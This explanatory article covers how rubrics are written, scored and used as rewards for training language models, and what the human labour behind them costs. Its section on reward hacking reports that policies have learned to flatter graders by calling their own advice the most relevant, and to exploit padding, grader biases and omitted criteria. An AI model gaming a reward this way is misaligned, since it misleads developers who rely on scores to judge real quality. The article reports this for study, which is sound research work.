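# Writing Evaluation Rubrics at Scale: What the Labour Costs and Why Fixed Criteria Become Incomplete During Training

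## What a rubric is and how it becomes a training reward

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for judging an answer that has no single correct form, such as medical advice or a research report. The idea comes from education, where a rubric is a scoring guide that sets out which aspects of a piece of work to assess and what stronger and weaker work looks like on each (Liu, Jin and colleagues, *The Rules of the Game*). Developers of large language models adopted rubrics, first to test their models and then to train them.

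Some tasks need no rubric because a program can check the result, by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one or by running code against tests. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* credits much of the recent gain in model capability to reinforcement learning on such tasks, in which the model tries many answers and the program rewards the correct ones. No comparable check exists for advice on how to treat a patient whose bleeding will not stop. Two good answers may have almost no sentences in common, and a bad answer may get nearly everything right but omit the most important instruction.

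Before rubrics, developers had other ways to train models on tasks with no answer key. The most common was to train a second model, a reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer. A reward model gives a single score without explaining it, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that such models tend to overfit to superficial features such as length and formatting. Developers could also ask a strong language model to rate each answer from 1 to 10, but they couldn't see what standard it applied. A rubric breaks the judgement into small questions, most of which can be answered yes or no.

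### Scoring an answer

In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) print a short rubric from HealthBench, a test for which physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 medical conversations. In the conversation it grades, a clinician reports that a patient with haemophilia has had a large bleed into a joint. The team has given clotting factor, but the patient's blood pressure is still dropping and the swelling is getting worse. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues use the rubric to score two answers. One is from DR. INFO, their own medical assistant. The other, invented for comparison, first tells the clinician to call the rapid response team, then recommends fluids, and gives no dose for the clotting factor.

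| Criterion | Weight | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences | +10 | not met: 0 | met: +10 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | met: −10 | not met: 0 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | met: +7 | met: +7 |
| Recommends factor replacement with a specific dose | +8 | not met: 0 | not met: 0 |
| Total | | −3 | +17 |

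The usual formula turns the total into a score:

> score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

The positive weights add up to 25, so the first answer scores −3/25 = −0.12 and the second 17/25 = 0.68. A criterion is "met" whenever its description fits the answer, so meeting a negative criterion lowers the score. The two answers differ only in the call for help, which changes the total by 20 points because the rubric adds points for an early call and subtracts points if there is none.

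The grader, which papers also call a judge or a verifier, is the model or person that decides whether an answer meets each criterion. In training it is nearly always a language model. A presence criterion, such as the one about fluids, requires an answer to include something, while an absence criterion, such as "avoids misinformation", requires it to leave something out.

Papers differ in how they handle negative scores and weights. Ravichandran and colleagues' pseudocode raises a negative score to zero. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the official HealthBench protocol as letting a single answer score below zero and setting a floor only on the average over all conversations. Gunjal and colleagues reword each fault as a virtue, so every weight is positive and an answer earns points for avoiding faults. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026),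 in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get the same effect by adding points for each fault avoided and dividing by the sum of the weights' absolute values. On that scale, the two answers above score 7/35 = 0.20 and 27/35 = 0.77. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses no weights and scores an answer by the share of criteria it meets, minus a penalty for bad formatting.

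All of these methods add scores together. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* because quite different patterns of success and failure can earn the same reward. In another of Ravichandran and colleagues' examples, a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is deteriorating, and the rubric gives 5 points for an early, clear emergency referral and 5 for staying relevant without asking for needless context. DR. INFO missed the referral and scored 0.5. An answer that made the referral but asked the clinician needless questions would also have scored 0.5.

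In the papers, "rubric" can mean the whole list or a single item on it. Gunjal and colleagues report an average of 7.5 "rubrics" per question, by which they mean 7.5 criteria. Ravichandran and colleagues use the word both ways in the same paper. It is clearer to call the list a "rubric" and each item a "criterion".

### One prompt or many, a test or a reward

A rubric can be written for one prompt or for many. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reprints a rubric that mixes prompt-specific and general criteria. The prompt asks a museum curator for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Half of the ten criteria are drawn from the request, such as naming exactly five artefacts and choosing each from a different culture and period. The other half, such as clear organisation, engaging language and no needless detail, could apply to almost any prompt.

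Shared lists have been used in training for longer than rubrics written for each prompt. The best-known is the "constitution" in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method, in which a model criticises and compares answers using general written principles. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats a constitution and a prompt's own rubric as the same kind of object, except that the constitution is fixed before anyone has seen the prompt and the rubric after. A shared list costs much less to write, but in the one direct comparison that Gunjal and colleagues made, a policy trained on a generic list did worse than those trained on rubrics written for each prompt. They attributed this to generic criteria missing what the particular prompt required.

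The other distinction is between testing a finished model and training one. The scoring can be identical, as Liu and colleagues note, but in a test the developer reads the result and the model stays as it was. In training, the score changes the model, the changed model writes new answers, and the same rubric scores those too. Training also requires more grading. Gunjal and colleagues' medical training set has about 20,000 prompts, and the model being trained writes 16 answers to each. At 7.5 criteria per prompt, checking every criterion separately would take about 2.4 million yes-or-no decisions for one pass through the data. A small flaw in a test rubric slightly distorts a measurement, but in training the model has thousands of chances to produce answers that exploit it.

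### One training step

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. It generates words partly at random, so the same prompt produces a different answer each time. The most common training method in this work, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), depends on that variety.

A step begins with the policy writing a group of answers to one prompt, often eight or sixteen. The grader checks each answer against the rubric, and the scoring formula gives each a number, the rubric reward. The training program then compares each reward with the others in its group:

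> advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ (group standard deviation)

Suppose a group contains four answers to the haemophilia question. Two are the answers in the table, which score −0.12 and 0.68. The third calls for help in its first sentence but meets no other criterion, so it scores 10/25 = 0.40. The fourth meets every positive criterion and scores 1.00. The mean is 0.49 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 0.41. The advantages are roughly −1.48, +0.46, −0.22 and +1.24.

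The program now adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The further an advantage is from zero, the stronger its effect. The program limits how far one step can move the policy, and many set-ups add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The updated policy then writes the next group of answers. Developers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, so that they can compare it at different stages of training.

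Training made the third answer less likely, even though it got the most urgent thing right, because the others in its group scored higher on average. GRPO uses only differences within a group, so some changes to the scoring formula have no effect. Mahmoud and colleagues' version shifts and rescales every score for a given prompt by the same amounts, but the subtraction and division undo both, leaving the same advantages as the usual formula. Raising negative scores to zero does make a difference, because a harmful answer would then score no lower than an empty one. A criterion that every answer in the group meets adds the same amount to each reward, so it doesn't affect the advantages. When nearly every answer meets a criterion, it has reached saturation.

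Likewise, any quality that no criterion covers can vary by any amount from answer to answer without changing the reward.

### *Rubrics as Rewards* and what followed

No single paper introduced rubrics for language models. According to Wolfe, they developed gradually as the instructions given to grading models became more detailed. But much of the work on training with a separate rubric for each prompt goes back to *Rubrics as Rewards*, which Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published in July 2025.

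"Rubrics as Rewards" used OpenAI models to write a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts, guided by a reference answer. Each criterion had one of four labels, each with its own weight: essential (1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or pitfall (0.9), the last for common mistakes to avoid. The model being trained was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and GPT-4o-mini did the grading. Compared with direct scoring from 1 to 10, the best version achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

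The best-performing version showed the grader the whole rubric and asked for a single overall rating instead of using the weighted sum. This spares the developer from tuning weights, but it hides how much each criterion counted. The comparison with direct scoring also favours the rubrics, because they drew on reference answers that the direct scorer didn't have. In a further experiment, with training prompts from HealthBench itself, the HealthBench score was 23.9% after training with direct scoring, 31.7% with scoring against a reference answer, and 35.9% with the rubric. The reference answer alone therefore provided about two-thirds of the rubric's gain over direct scoring. GPT-4o-mini was also the grader both in training and on HealthBench, so a policy that had learned to exploit this grader's biases would also have scored higher on the test. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is less open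 to this doubt, because its questions have answer keys.

Many later methods build on this design. Liu and colleagues' survey, from May 2026, lists nineteen ways of constructing rubrics, starting with *Rubrics as Rewards*. Commercial developers also use the general approach. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using rubric-guided training data for tasks that are hard to verify and training the policy itself to act as the grader. Shan and Shao find signs of similar practice in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, but they note that developers often document it only in part.

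### When the reward rises and the answers do not improve

A rubric reward is a proxy for the quality people want in an answer. Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises but that quality stays the same or falls. It requires no intent, because GRPO makes high-scoring answers more likely regardless of why they scored well.

Sometimes the reason is a mistake by the grader. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which policies learned to praise themselves by announcing that the advice to come was the most relevant, and graders often believed it. In other cases the grader judges every criterion correctly, but the rubric omits a quality that matters to the people who wanted the answer. In the paper's chemistry example, the prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric's only criterion gives 9 points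 for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that mentions this gets full marks whether it goes on to add that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide or digresses into the solubility of calcium carbonate. Because the rubric scores neither addition, training doesn't favour the useful one over the irrelevant one.

The rubric reward cannot show what the rubric omits, so finding an omission requires another measure. Mahmoud and colleagues use a rubric-free judgement, in which strong models compare answers overall without seeing the rubric.

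Most rubrics used in training are static, meaning that a person or a model writes them beforehand and they don't change. In *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), for example, a model writes five to seven criteria for each query before training starts, and these are used for the whole run. Whoever writes a static rubric has to guess the policy's failure modes, the recurring errors in its answers, before they appear. Gunjal and colleagues' results suggest that models guess poorly. When they removed all the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the trained policy's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They tentatively suggest that writing useful pitfall criteria requires foreseeing the most common or most serious errors, which often takes human intuition and expertise.

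An evolving rubric is one whose criteria change during training. OnlineRubrics, a method from Rezaei and colleagues, compares answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version. A language model turns the differences into new criteria, and the method adds these to the prompt's rubric before the next update. Five of the nineteen construction methods in Liu and colleagues' table work online in this way.

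## Writing a rubric by hand

Rubric writers follow much the same steps in any subject. They choose a prompt, list what a good answer must contain and how an answer might go wrong, split items that combine several demands, set weights, try the rubric on real answers and have someone else review it. This invented prompt can illustrate each step: "I've just burned my hand on a hot pan. It's red and it hurts, but there are no blisters. What should I do?"

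### From a prompt to a finished rubric

The prompt has to contain enough information for an author to decide what a good answer is. The words "no blisters" help because blisters on the hand would change the advice. Authors find prompts in different places. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used ideas from user forums, question-and-answer sites and brainstorming sessions to write the 101 prompts in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*. These prompts are for "deep research" agents, which search the web at length and write a report. For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked scientists, financiers and consultants to provide tasks they might give a junior colleague and to explain briefly how they arrived at each one.

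Next the author lists what a good answer should contain. Sharma and colleagues separate explicit requirements, which the prompt states, from implicit ones, which a well-informed person would expect anyway. The user with the burn asks only what to do, so nearly all the requirements are implicit. The answer should say how long to hold the burn under cool running water, advise taking off any rings before the fingers swell, and explain when to see a doctor. An author who lists only what the prompt states will miss much of what separates good answers from bad ones. When Sharma and colleagues tested three commercial research agents, implicit requirements and the synthesis of several sources together accounted for 45–50% of the failures.

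The rubric writer then lists the likely faults. Some people put ice, butter or toothpaste on burns, and all three can make the injury worse, so the rubric should penalise an answer that recommends any of them. Gunjal and colleagues had trouble with pitfall criteria, which suggests that faults are hard to foresee, so it helps to read some model answers first.

A first draft might have four items:

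- Gives accurate and helpful first-aid advice.
- Says to cool the burn under running water for 20 minutes and take off any rings.
- Explains clearly when to see a doctor.
- Mentions ice, butter or toothpaste (a fault).

The second item combines three demands. If an answer covers the water and the time but omits the rings, a strict grader will give it no marks and a lenient grader will give it full marks. In Mahmoud and colleagues' analysis, which Shan and Shao summarise, 36% of grading failures came from treating a compound criterion as met when only part of it was.

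Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, measured how much compound criteria change scores. They used HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations with 1,135 physician-written criteria, some of which take the form "at least one of the following" or "all of the following". They split these into separate criteria, divided the points equally, and had the same model grade the same answers again. In the affected conversations, splitting the "all of" criteria raised scores by 18.9 percentage points, because answers could now earn partial credit. Splitting the "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, depending on the answering model and the grader, because an answer that met one of four options had received full marks and now received a quarter. Both effects reverse for penalties.

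None of this changed the ranking of the six models that Dixit and Hosseini compared, so for a leaderboard the problem may be minor. It matters more in training, because under a strict grader an "all of" criterion gives an answer with two of the three parts the same reward as an answer with none. Splitting a criterion isn't always right, because, as Dixit and Hosseini point out, the author may mean "at least one of". In the burn example, an answer needs to mention only one warning sign, and it should be penalised for recommending either butter or toothpaste.

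For the weights, Sharma and colleagues use a scale from −5 to +5. Criteria at +4 or +5 are mandatory, meaning that an answer without them is fundamentally flawed, and those at −4 or −5 describe errors that make an answer harmful or invalid. Everything from −3 to +3 is optional. On that scale the burn rubric might end up like this:

| | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tells the user to hold the burn under cool running water | +5 |
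| 2 | Gives a cooling time between 10 and 30 minutes | +2 |
| 3 | Tells the user to take off rings or other jewellery near the burn | +1 |
| 4 | Names at least one sign that calls for medical help, such as blisters or numbness | +2 |
| 5 | Recommends putting ice, butter or toothpaste on the burn | −5 |

The rubric no longer includes the item about accurate and helpful advice, because graders would apply it in different ways. The drawback is that the remaining criteria penalise a false statement only if it is about one of three home remedies.

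"Mandatory" is also weaker than it sounds, because in Sharma and colleagues' formula an answer that misses a mandatory criterion loses only that criterion's points and can make them up on other criteria. *OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of office work, reports both a weighted score and a pass rate, which counts a task only if the answer meets every applicable required criterion. The two measures ranked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra differently. Opus passed more of the tasks (50.7% against 39.4%), but Terra had the higher weighted score (76.1 against 67.5).

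The next step is to try the rubric on real answers, though this example uses three invented ones. The positive weights add up to 10, which keeps the arithmetic easy.

| Answer | Criteria met | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hold it under cool running water for 20 minutes, take off your rings, and see a doctor if it blisters. | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 |
| Hold it under cool running water for 20 minutes. Don't put ice or butter on it. | 1, 2 | 0.70 |
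| Hold it under cool running water for a minute, then put some butter on it. | 1, 5 | 0.00 |

The middle answer shows why the trial is worth doing. The first draft of the rubric penalised any answer that *mentions* ice, butter or toothpaste, so the middle answer would have lost five points for correctly warning against them and scored 0.20. The author may not notice this problem until an answer contains such a warning.

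Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) use trial scores to review *LIFESEARCH*, a benchmark of everyday and professional research tasks. They check tasks with unusually low scores for flaws in the rubric and tighten tasks that turn out too easy. In ProfBench, the person who writes each rubric also applies it to answers from three models and must give a brief reason for every yes or no.

### Rules for wording criteria

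The repairs to the burn rubric follow drafting rules that appear, under various names, in most of this work.

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: one demand per criterion | "Says to cool the burn under running water for 20 minutes and take off any rings" | Criteria 1, 2 and 3 |
| Objective: different graders would reach the same verdict | "Explains clearly when to see a doctor" | "Names at least one sign that calls for medical help, such as blisters or numbness" |
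| Self-contained: the grader needs no other information | "Gives the recommended cooling time" | "Gives a cooling time between 10 and 30 minutes" |
| Non-overlapping: no quality counts twice | "Says to cool the burn" alongside "Tells the user to hold the burn under cool running water" | Only the second |
| Jointly exhaustive: together the criteria cover everything that matters | "Tells the user to hold the burn under cool running water" as the whole rubric | Add "Names at least one sign that calls for medical help", and so on |

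*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an atomic criterion as one for which the grader decides "whether" and never "how much". Some authors allow a middle verdict instead of splitting every criterion. Sharma and colleagues let the grader mark a criterion as partially satisfied, and the grader's agreement with humans was about 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.72–0.76 with a plain yes or no. Part of that gap arises because three options leave more room to disagree than two, but it is large enough to favour splitting.

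A criterion can require some judgement and still count as objective. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, adding short examples in brackets raised the grader's agreement with people by 0.01 to 0.03. Having a model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered agreement by about 0.2, which they attributed to shifts in meaning and emphasis. Even carefully reviewed rubrics can contain vague wording, such as the *ProfBench* criterion "Present findings clearly to allow for effective use".

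A criterion most needs to be self-contained when the grader sees little else. ProfBench's grader receives the answer and one criterion, without the original prompt, so a criterion such as "answers the user's second question" would be useless. Wang, Jin and colleagues require rubric writers to look up each fact in an authoritative source and write it into the criterion, along with any tolerance. If the user wants about 100 words, the criterion might accept 80 to 120. A precise criterion can exclude good answers, so when a prompt asks for a recommendation, they score how well the answer compares the options and meets the user's constraints, and they keep criteria about particular examples optional unless the prompt requires those examples.

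Dependence between criteria is easy to mistake for overlap. An answer that meets criterion 2, on the cooling time, will almost always meet criterion 1, on the water, but the two test different things. An answer that says to use cool water but gives no time meets only criterion 1.

Authors can confirm that a rubric follows the other rules, but not that it is "jointly exhaustive", because they can only check that its criteria cover the requirements they have thought of. The burn rubric, which looks complete, would still give 1.00 to an answer that began with four paragraphs on the layers of the skin before mentioning water.

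### Two ways of organising the authors

Sharma and colleagues, at Scale AI, divided the work among three people. The first wrote a prompt and its criteria. The second reviewed them and sent them back until both were satisfied. The third then checked them independently and made any last adjustments. The finished rubrics have 20 to 43 criteria per prompt and 2,593 in total. They cover six areas: explicit requirements, implicit requirements, synthesis of information, use of references, quality of communication and adherence to instructions. Sharma and colleagues call all three people experts, meaning people with a strong science or engineering background and skill in designing tasks. They worked only on subjects they knew but weren't necessarily specialists in them.

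No language model drafted any of the criteria. Sharma and colleagues worried that people who only checked a model's draft would anchor on it, correcting the listed items without asking what was missing. The concern is plausible, but they did not test it. Their experiment with rephrased criteria tested only whether a model can improve the wording of a rubric that people have already written.

ProfBench also bars language models from every stage, but one professional handles each task, from writing the prompt to grading the answers. Reviewers with experience in the same field approve each stage before the next begins. That professional writes roughly 15 to 60 criteria per task and must give each one a justification, an importance and a type (extracting information, reasoning or style). The written justification gives reviewers something to dispute. If the writer can't explain why a finance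 memo should mention a fund's liquidity policy, the criterion probably reflects habit. Wang, Jung and colleagues don't compare rubrics written with and without justifications, so it is unknown how much the requirement helps.

Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. Wang, Jung and colleagues present this as a sign of high standards, and it may well be, but it also means that well-qualified professionals writing about their own field often produced criteria that a colleague wanted to change. The finished criteria were easy to apply consistently. When two further annotators repeated 1,127 of the grading decisions, agreement was 0.91 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Graders can agree that closely even when a rubric leaves out something important, because they only consider the criteria they are given.

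### What reviewers change

OfficeTown documents expert review on a larger scale, but a language model had drafted the rubrics. Wei and colleagues recruited 71 experts in eight professional fields, who examined 32,274 criteria for 1,051 candidate tasks. The researchers instructed them to consider whether each criterion was professionally correct, clear and possible to assess, whether it duplicated another, and whether it ruled out valid alternatives. The experts also rated each criterion's importance on a four-level scale from "critical" to "optional".

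The experts made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split criteria, about one for every eight criteria. ProfBench's much higher figure of 41.4% is not directly comparable, because it counts every criterion flagged over several rounds of revision. The OfficeTown count also leaves out additions. Reviewers could point out missing requirements, but Wei and colleagues do not report how often they did, which would be the best measure of how incomplete the drafts were. The released benchmark keeps 4,836 criteria for 406 tasks, some of them adapted after the experts had finished.

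### Eight kinds of fault

*RIFT* (Rubric Failure Mode Taxonomy; Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) gives reviewers names for eight kinds of fault in rubrics. It is based on 85 rubrics, some written by humans and some generated by models. Three experts first wrote free-form criticisms of a first batch, and a language model proposed categories from these. The experts then labelled the rubrics with the categories, noted any problem that fitted none of them, and revised the list together. They stopped after four rounds, when no new kinds of fault were appearing.

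The table below gives an example of each fault from the paper, the share of human-written rubrics that had the fault, and how accurately a language model, GPT-5.2, detected it. Accuracy is measured by F1, which is 1 when the model finds every case with no false alarms and 0 when it finds none.

| Fault | What is wrong, with an example | Human-written rubrics | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Uses a vague term without saying what counts: a "clear and sufficiently detailed" summary | 52.6% | 0.86 |
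| Non-atomic | Combines demands that could be scored separately: 10 points for being clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging | 26.3% | 0.64 |
| Ungrounded | Requires a factual check without supplying the facts or a procedure: "Totals are correct", for 30 invoices | 42.1% | 0.44 |
| Misaligned or rigid | Tests the wrong thing, or is stricter than the prompt: academic citations in a haiku | 63.2% | 0.75 |
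| Missing criteria | Leaves a requirement of the prompt uncovered: no check for the subject line the user wanted on an email | 47.4% | 0.69 |
| Hackable | Rewards padding: points for ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not | 0.0% | 0.00 |
| Low signal | Gives good and bad answers similar scores: "Response is helpful", for a database query | 21.1% | 0.67 |
| Redundant | Scores the same quality twice: "Clear writing" and "Clarity of prose" | 26.3% | 0.64 |

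Nearly half of the human-written rubrics lacked a criterion for something the prompt called for, including some from ResearchRubrics that had already passed through three people. The sample was small and may have contained as few as 19 rubrics, since all the percentages are multiples of one nineteenth. The labels also involve judgement. Pairs of experts agreed 87% of the time on whether a rubric had a given fault, but only 80% of the time on "misaligned or rigid", because people differ over how strict is too strict.

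The best detection score, an F1 of 0.86 for subjective wording, may be little better than flagging every rubric. If the 50 test rubrics resembled the ones behind the prevalence figures, around 70% or more of them were subjective, and flagging them all would have scored above 0.8. The 0.75 for misaligned or rigid criteria is better evidence of detection, because that fault was much rarer. The model found none of the hackable rubrics, but there were probably only a handful to find. Simpler signals did better on some faults. Variation in a rubric's scores across several answers to the same prompt identified ungrounded criteria with an F1 of 0.72, although Qi and colleagues chose the cut-off on the same rubrics they tested it on.

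Dixit and Hosseini had five models apply the same eight definitions to HealthBench Professional. Depending on the model, the share of conversations with a hackable rubric ranged from 1.6% to 41.9%, and the share with a low-signal rubric ranged from 12.4% to 89.7%. The models' agreement on which items were at fault was only slightly better than chance, though they agreed closely on whether an answer met a criterion. Most of the five models did agree that 89% of the conversations lacked at least one criterion the prompt implied. That is believable, since each conversation has only about two criteria, but no physician has checked how many of those omissions matter.

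## What the human labour costs

ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours of work for 101 prompts, according to Sharma and colleagues. That is about 28 hours per prompt, or 65 minutes for each of its 2,593 criteria. Other projects report smaller totals, but they count different things.

### Hours per rubric

Wang and colleagues say each professional spent around 10 to 20 hours on a task for ProfBench. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) reports a little over 1,100 hours of auditors' time. The benchmark tests whether AI agents can complete and review workpapers, the spreadsheets in which auditors record what they checked and concluded.

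| Benchmark | Total hours | Hours per task | Minutes per criterion | What the hours cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics | over 2,800 | 28 | 65 | Prompts, criteria and review by two more people |
| ProfBench | 800–1,600 | 10–20 | 20–39 | Prompts, criteria and the grading of three answers per task, but not the reviewers' time |
| FinancialAuditBench | just over 1,100 | 12 | not comparable | Invented company records, tasks, reference answers and the refinement of rubrics |

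Review explains part of the gap between the top two rows. ProfBench's 10 to 20 hours cover only the author's work. If the reviewers spent half as long as the author, the total would be 15 to 30 hours per task, a range that includes ResearchRubrics' 28. But the author's hours also include about 92 grading decisions per task, which would take about three hours at two minutes each.

The FinancialAuditBench figure is the least informative about rubrics. Auditors need consistent records, so Huang and colleagues built six fictional companies with an average of 179 files each, and auditors repeatedly checked the files for contradictions and implausible numbers. A senior auditor drafted example rubrics only for the core areas. An AI model extended the pattern to the remaining tasks, and certified accountants revised the results after trying them on several models' work. The rubrics are also much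 shorter than those in ResearchRubrics, with about ten criteria per workpaper.

Before writing the first criterion, someone has to think of a prompt, read up on the subject and decide what a good answer looks like. That work is the same however many criteria follow, so a long rubric can cost more than a short one per prompt but less per criterion. A price per rubric therefore means little without the number of criteria. ResearchRubrics has about 26 per prompt, while HealthBench Professional has about two.

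HealthBench is the largest of these projects, but its best-known figures don't show how many hours the work took. OpenAI recruited 262 physicians, who wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, roughly ten per conversation. At ResearchRubrics' 65 minutes per criterion, this would have taken about 53,000 hours, or 200 per physician. At 20 minutes, the low end of ProfBench's range, it would have taken about 16,000 hours, or 62 per physician. The lower estimate seems more plausible, since most medical conversations need less research than a long report, but both are extrapolated from other projects.

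### Pay

The pay for this work varies even more than the hours. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers evaluate legal documents written by a language model. Forty of them came through the data company Snorkel AI, which typically paid $100 to $150 an hour depending on seniority and practice area. These lawyers applied rubrics that other experts had written, so the rate is only indirect evidence of what a lawyer would charge to write a rubric.

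The remaining 11 lawyers worked for free through their firms' pro bono programmes. Yang and colleagues value those lawyers' time at $1,000 an hour and the Snorkel lawyers' time at $125, for an estimated total of $48,500 over 242 hours. These figures imply that the law firms contributed only about 21 hours but more than 40% of the value. The most sought-after experts can therefore account for a large share of a budget even when they do little of the work.

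Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to produce training data for AI developers, says on its website that it pays an average of $86 an hour. Mercor's job postings ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts, according to *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'* (Angelo, 2026). The average also covers work other than writing rubrics. One worker in the article had spent about six months transcribing videos and rating AI-generated ones.

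More recent advertisements suggest that $86 is well above the middle of the market. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* gave a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates on 49 platforms, with typical pay between $35 and $150. Rates vary widely by employer. In the same website's *The AI Training Rate Card*, Surge AI advertised $300 an hour for roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, while Volga Partners advertised $24. Advertised rates don't show how many hours of work a successful applicant receives.

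General researchers cost less than specialists. In *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, Mercor offers $50 to $60 an hour for writing research questions, answers and "evaluation materials", and asks for a master's student or a graduate with two or three years' experience. Writers also need some training. Mercor's *Rubric Academy Fellowship* is an optional course of three to five hours on prompts, ideal answers and the structure of rubrics. It pays $50 to $150 in total, which works out at $10 to $50 an hour.

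ProfBench paid its rubric writers at the high end. Wang and colleagues say the hourly rate often exceeded what a full-time job in the same profession would pay, because the project wanted the best-qualified people. A rate of $100 an hour is therefore reasonable for specialists but too high for rubrics that a well-read generalist could write. That rate also excludes whatever the data company charges for recruitment and management.

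### The workforce

Mercor told Angelo that it had hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, four-fifths of them in the United States. By October 2026 it said that about 30,000 professionals worked on its platform each week, according to a Chinese-language article by 科技迷M (2026), *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"). The article also says that AI companies have together spent billions of dollars having professionals write detailed standards for good work. Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, has grown even faster. The Information reports that its gross annualised revenue from AI training rose from $5–10 million to nearly $1 billion within a year. That revenue comes from all kinds of training data, so it doesn't measure how much developers spend on rubrics.

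Many of Mercor's contractors probably work only a few hours a week. Angelo reports that the company pays out about $2 million a day, which at $86 an hour buys around 23,000 hours of work a day. Divided among 30,000 people, that averages five to six hours each per week. The payout figure dates from January, and payouts may have grown since, but the result fits what workers describe.

科技迷M tells the story of one worker under the pseudonym Katya. She had moved from freelance journalism into content marketing, but found that AI had automated much of the work. Mercor put her on a project with several hundred others. They invented questions that a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took several hours and then went to other workers for review. Nobody told her whose model she was helping to train; the managers called the company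 "the client". She liked the work and the pay was good, but the project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a manager announced that it had been cancelled. She had been counting on the income to rent a flat.

Mercor warns in its advertisement for generalists that projects may end early, so Katya's experience was within the terms, but one account can't show how common it is. Other reports describe similar insecurity. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people who do this work alongside a full-time job. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report on US data workers in general, records complaints about waiting for work, unpaid training, time pressure and unclear evaluation standards. When some of the time is unpaid, the money spent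 on a rubric understates the labour it took. Short contracts also make rubrics harder to maintain, because the person who wrote one may have left by the time it needs revising, and a replacement has to work out why each criterion is there.

### Writing rubrics for a whole training set

A benchmark can manage with a hundred prompts, but training usually needs thousands. A set of 32,325 prompts from RubricHub, a collection of prompts with rubrics, gives a realistic size for an estimate. If each rubric took 28 hours at $100 an hour, the cost would be:

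> 32,325 prompts × 28 hours × $100 = $90.5 million

This is about 905,000 hours of work, or a year of full-time work for 450 people. Based on the payout and average wage that Mercor stated in January, the company's entire contractor workforce would need 39 days to do it. The largest developers could afford this, but a university group couldn't.

The estimate is proportional to both the hourly rate and the hours per task. At the median advertised rate of $50 an hour, the total falls to $45 million. At $100 an hour and ProfBench's 10 to 20 hours per task, it is between $32 million and $65 million. The ResearchRubrics procedure would be expensive for a training set of this size at any plausible rate.

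A clinical study reports a far lower cost of $29.50 per rubric. At that price, rubrics for the same 32,325 prompts would cost about $950,000, roughly 1/95 of the higher estimate. But at $100 an hour, $29.50 pays for less than 18 minutes of work, about a quarter of the time ResearchRubrics needed for a single criterion, so the two prices can't be for the same product. A developer who budgets $29.50 per rubric has to accept fewer criteria, an easier task or much less research and review.

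### Applying the criteria

The costs above cover only writing the rubrics. A person or an automated grader must also apply the criteria to every answer, and that work grows with the number of answers. In JudgmentBench, lawyers took a median of 4.73 minutes to score one answer with a rubric, and most of those rubrics had fewer than 20 criteria.

If the policy writes 16 answers to each of the 32,325 prompts, one pass through the training set produces 517,200 answers. At 4.73 minutes each, people would need about 41,000 hours to grade them, which would cost $4.1 million at $100 an hour. A second pass would cost the same again, because the policy writes new answers each time. Grading a benchmark costs much less, which is why ProfBench could afford to have professionals grade three answers per task.

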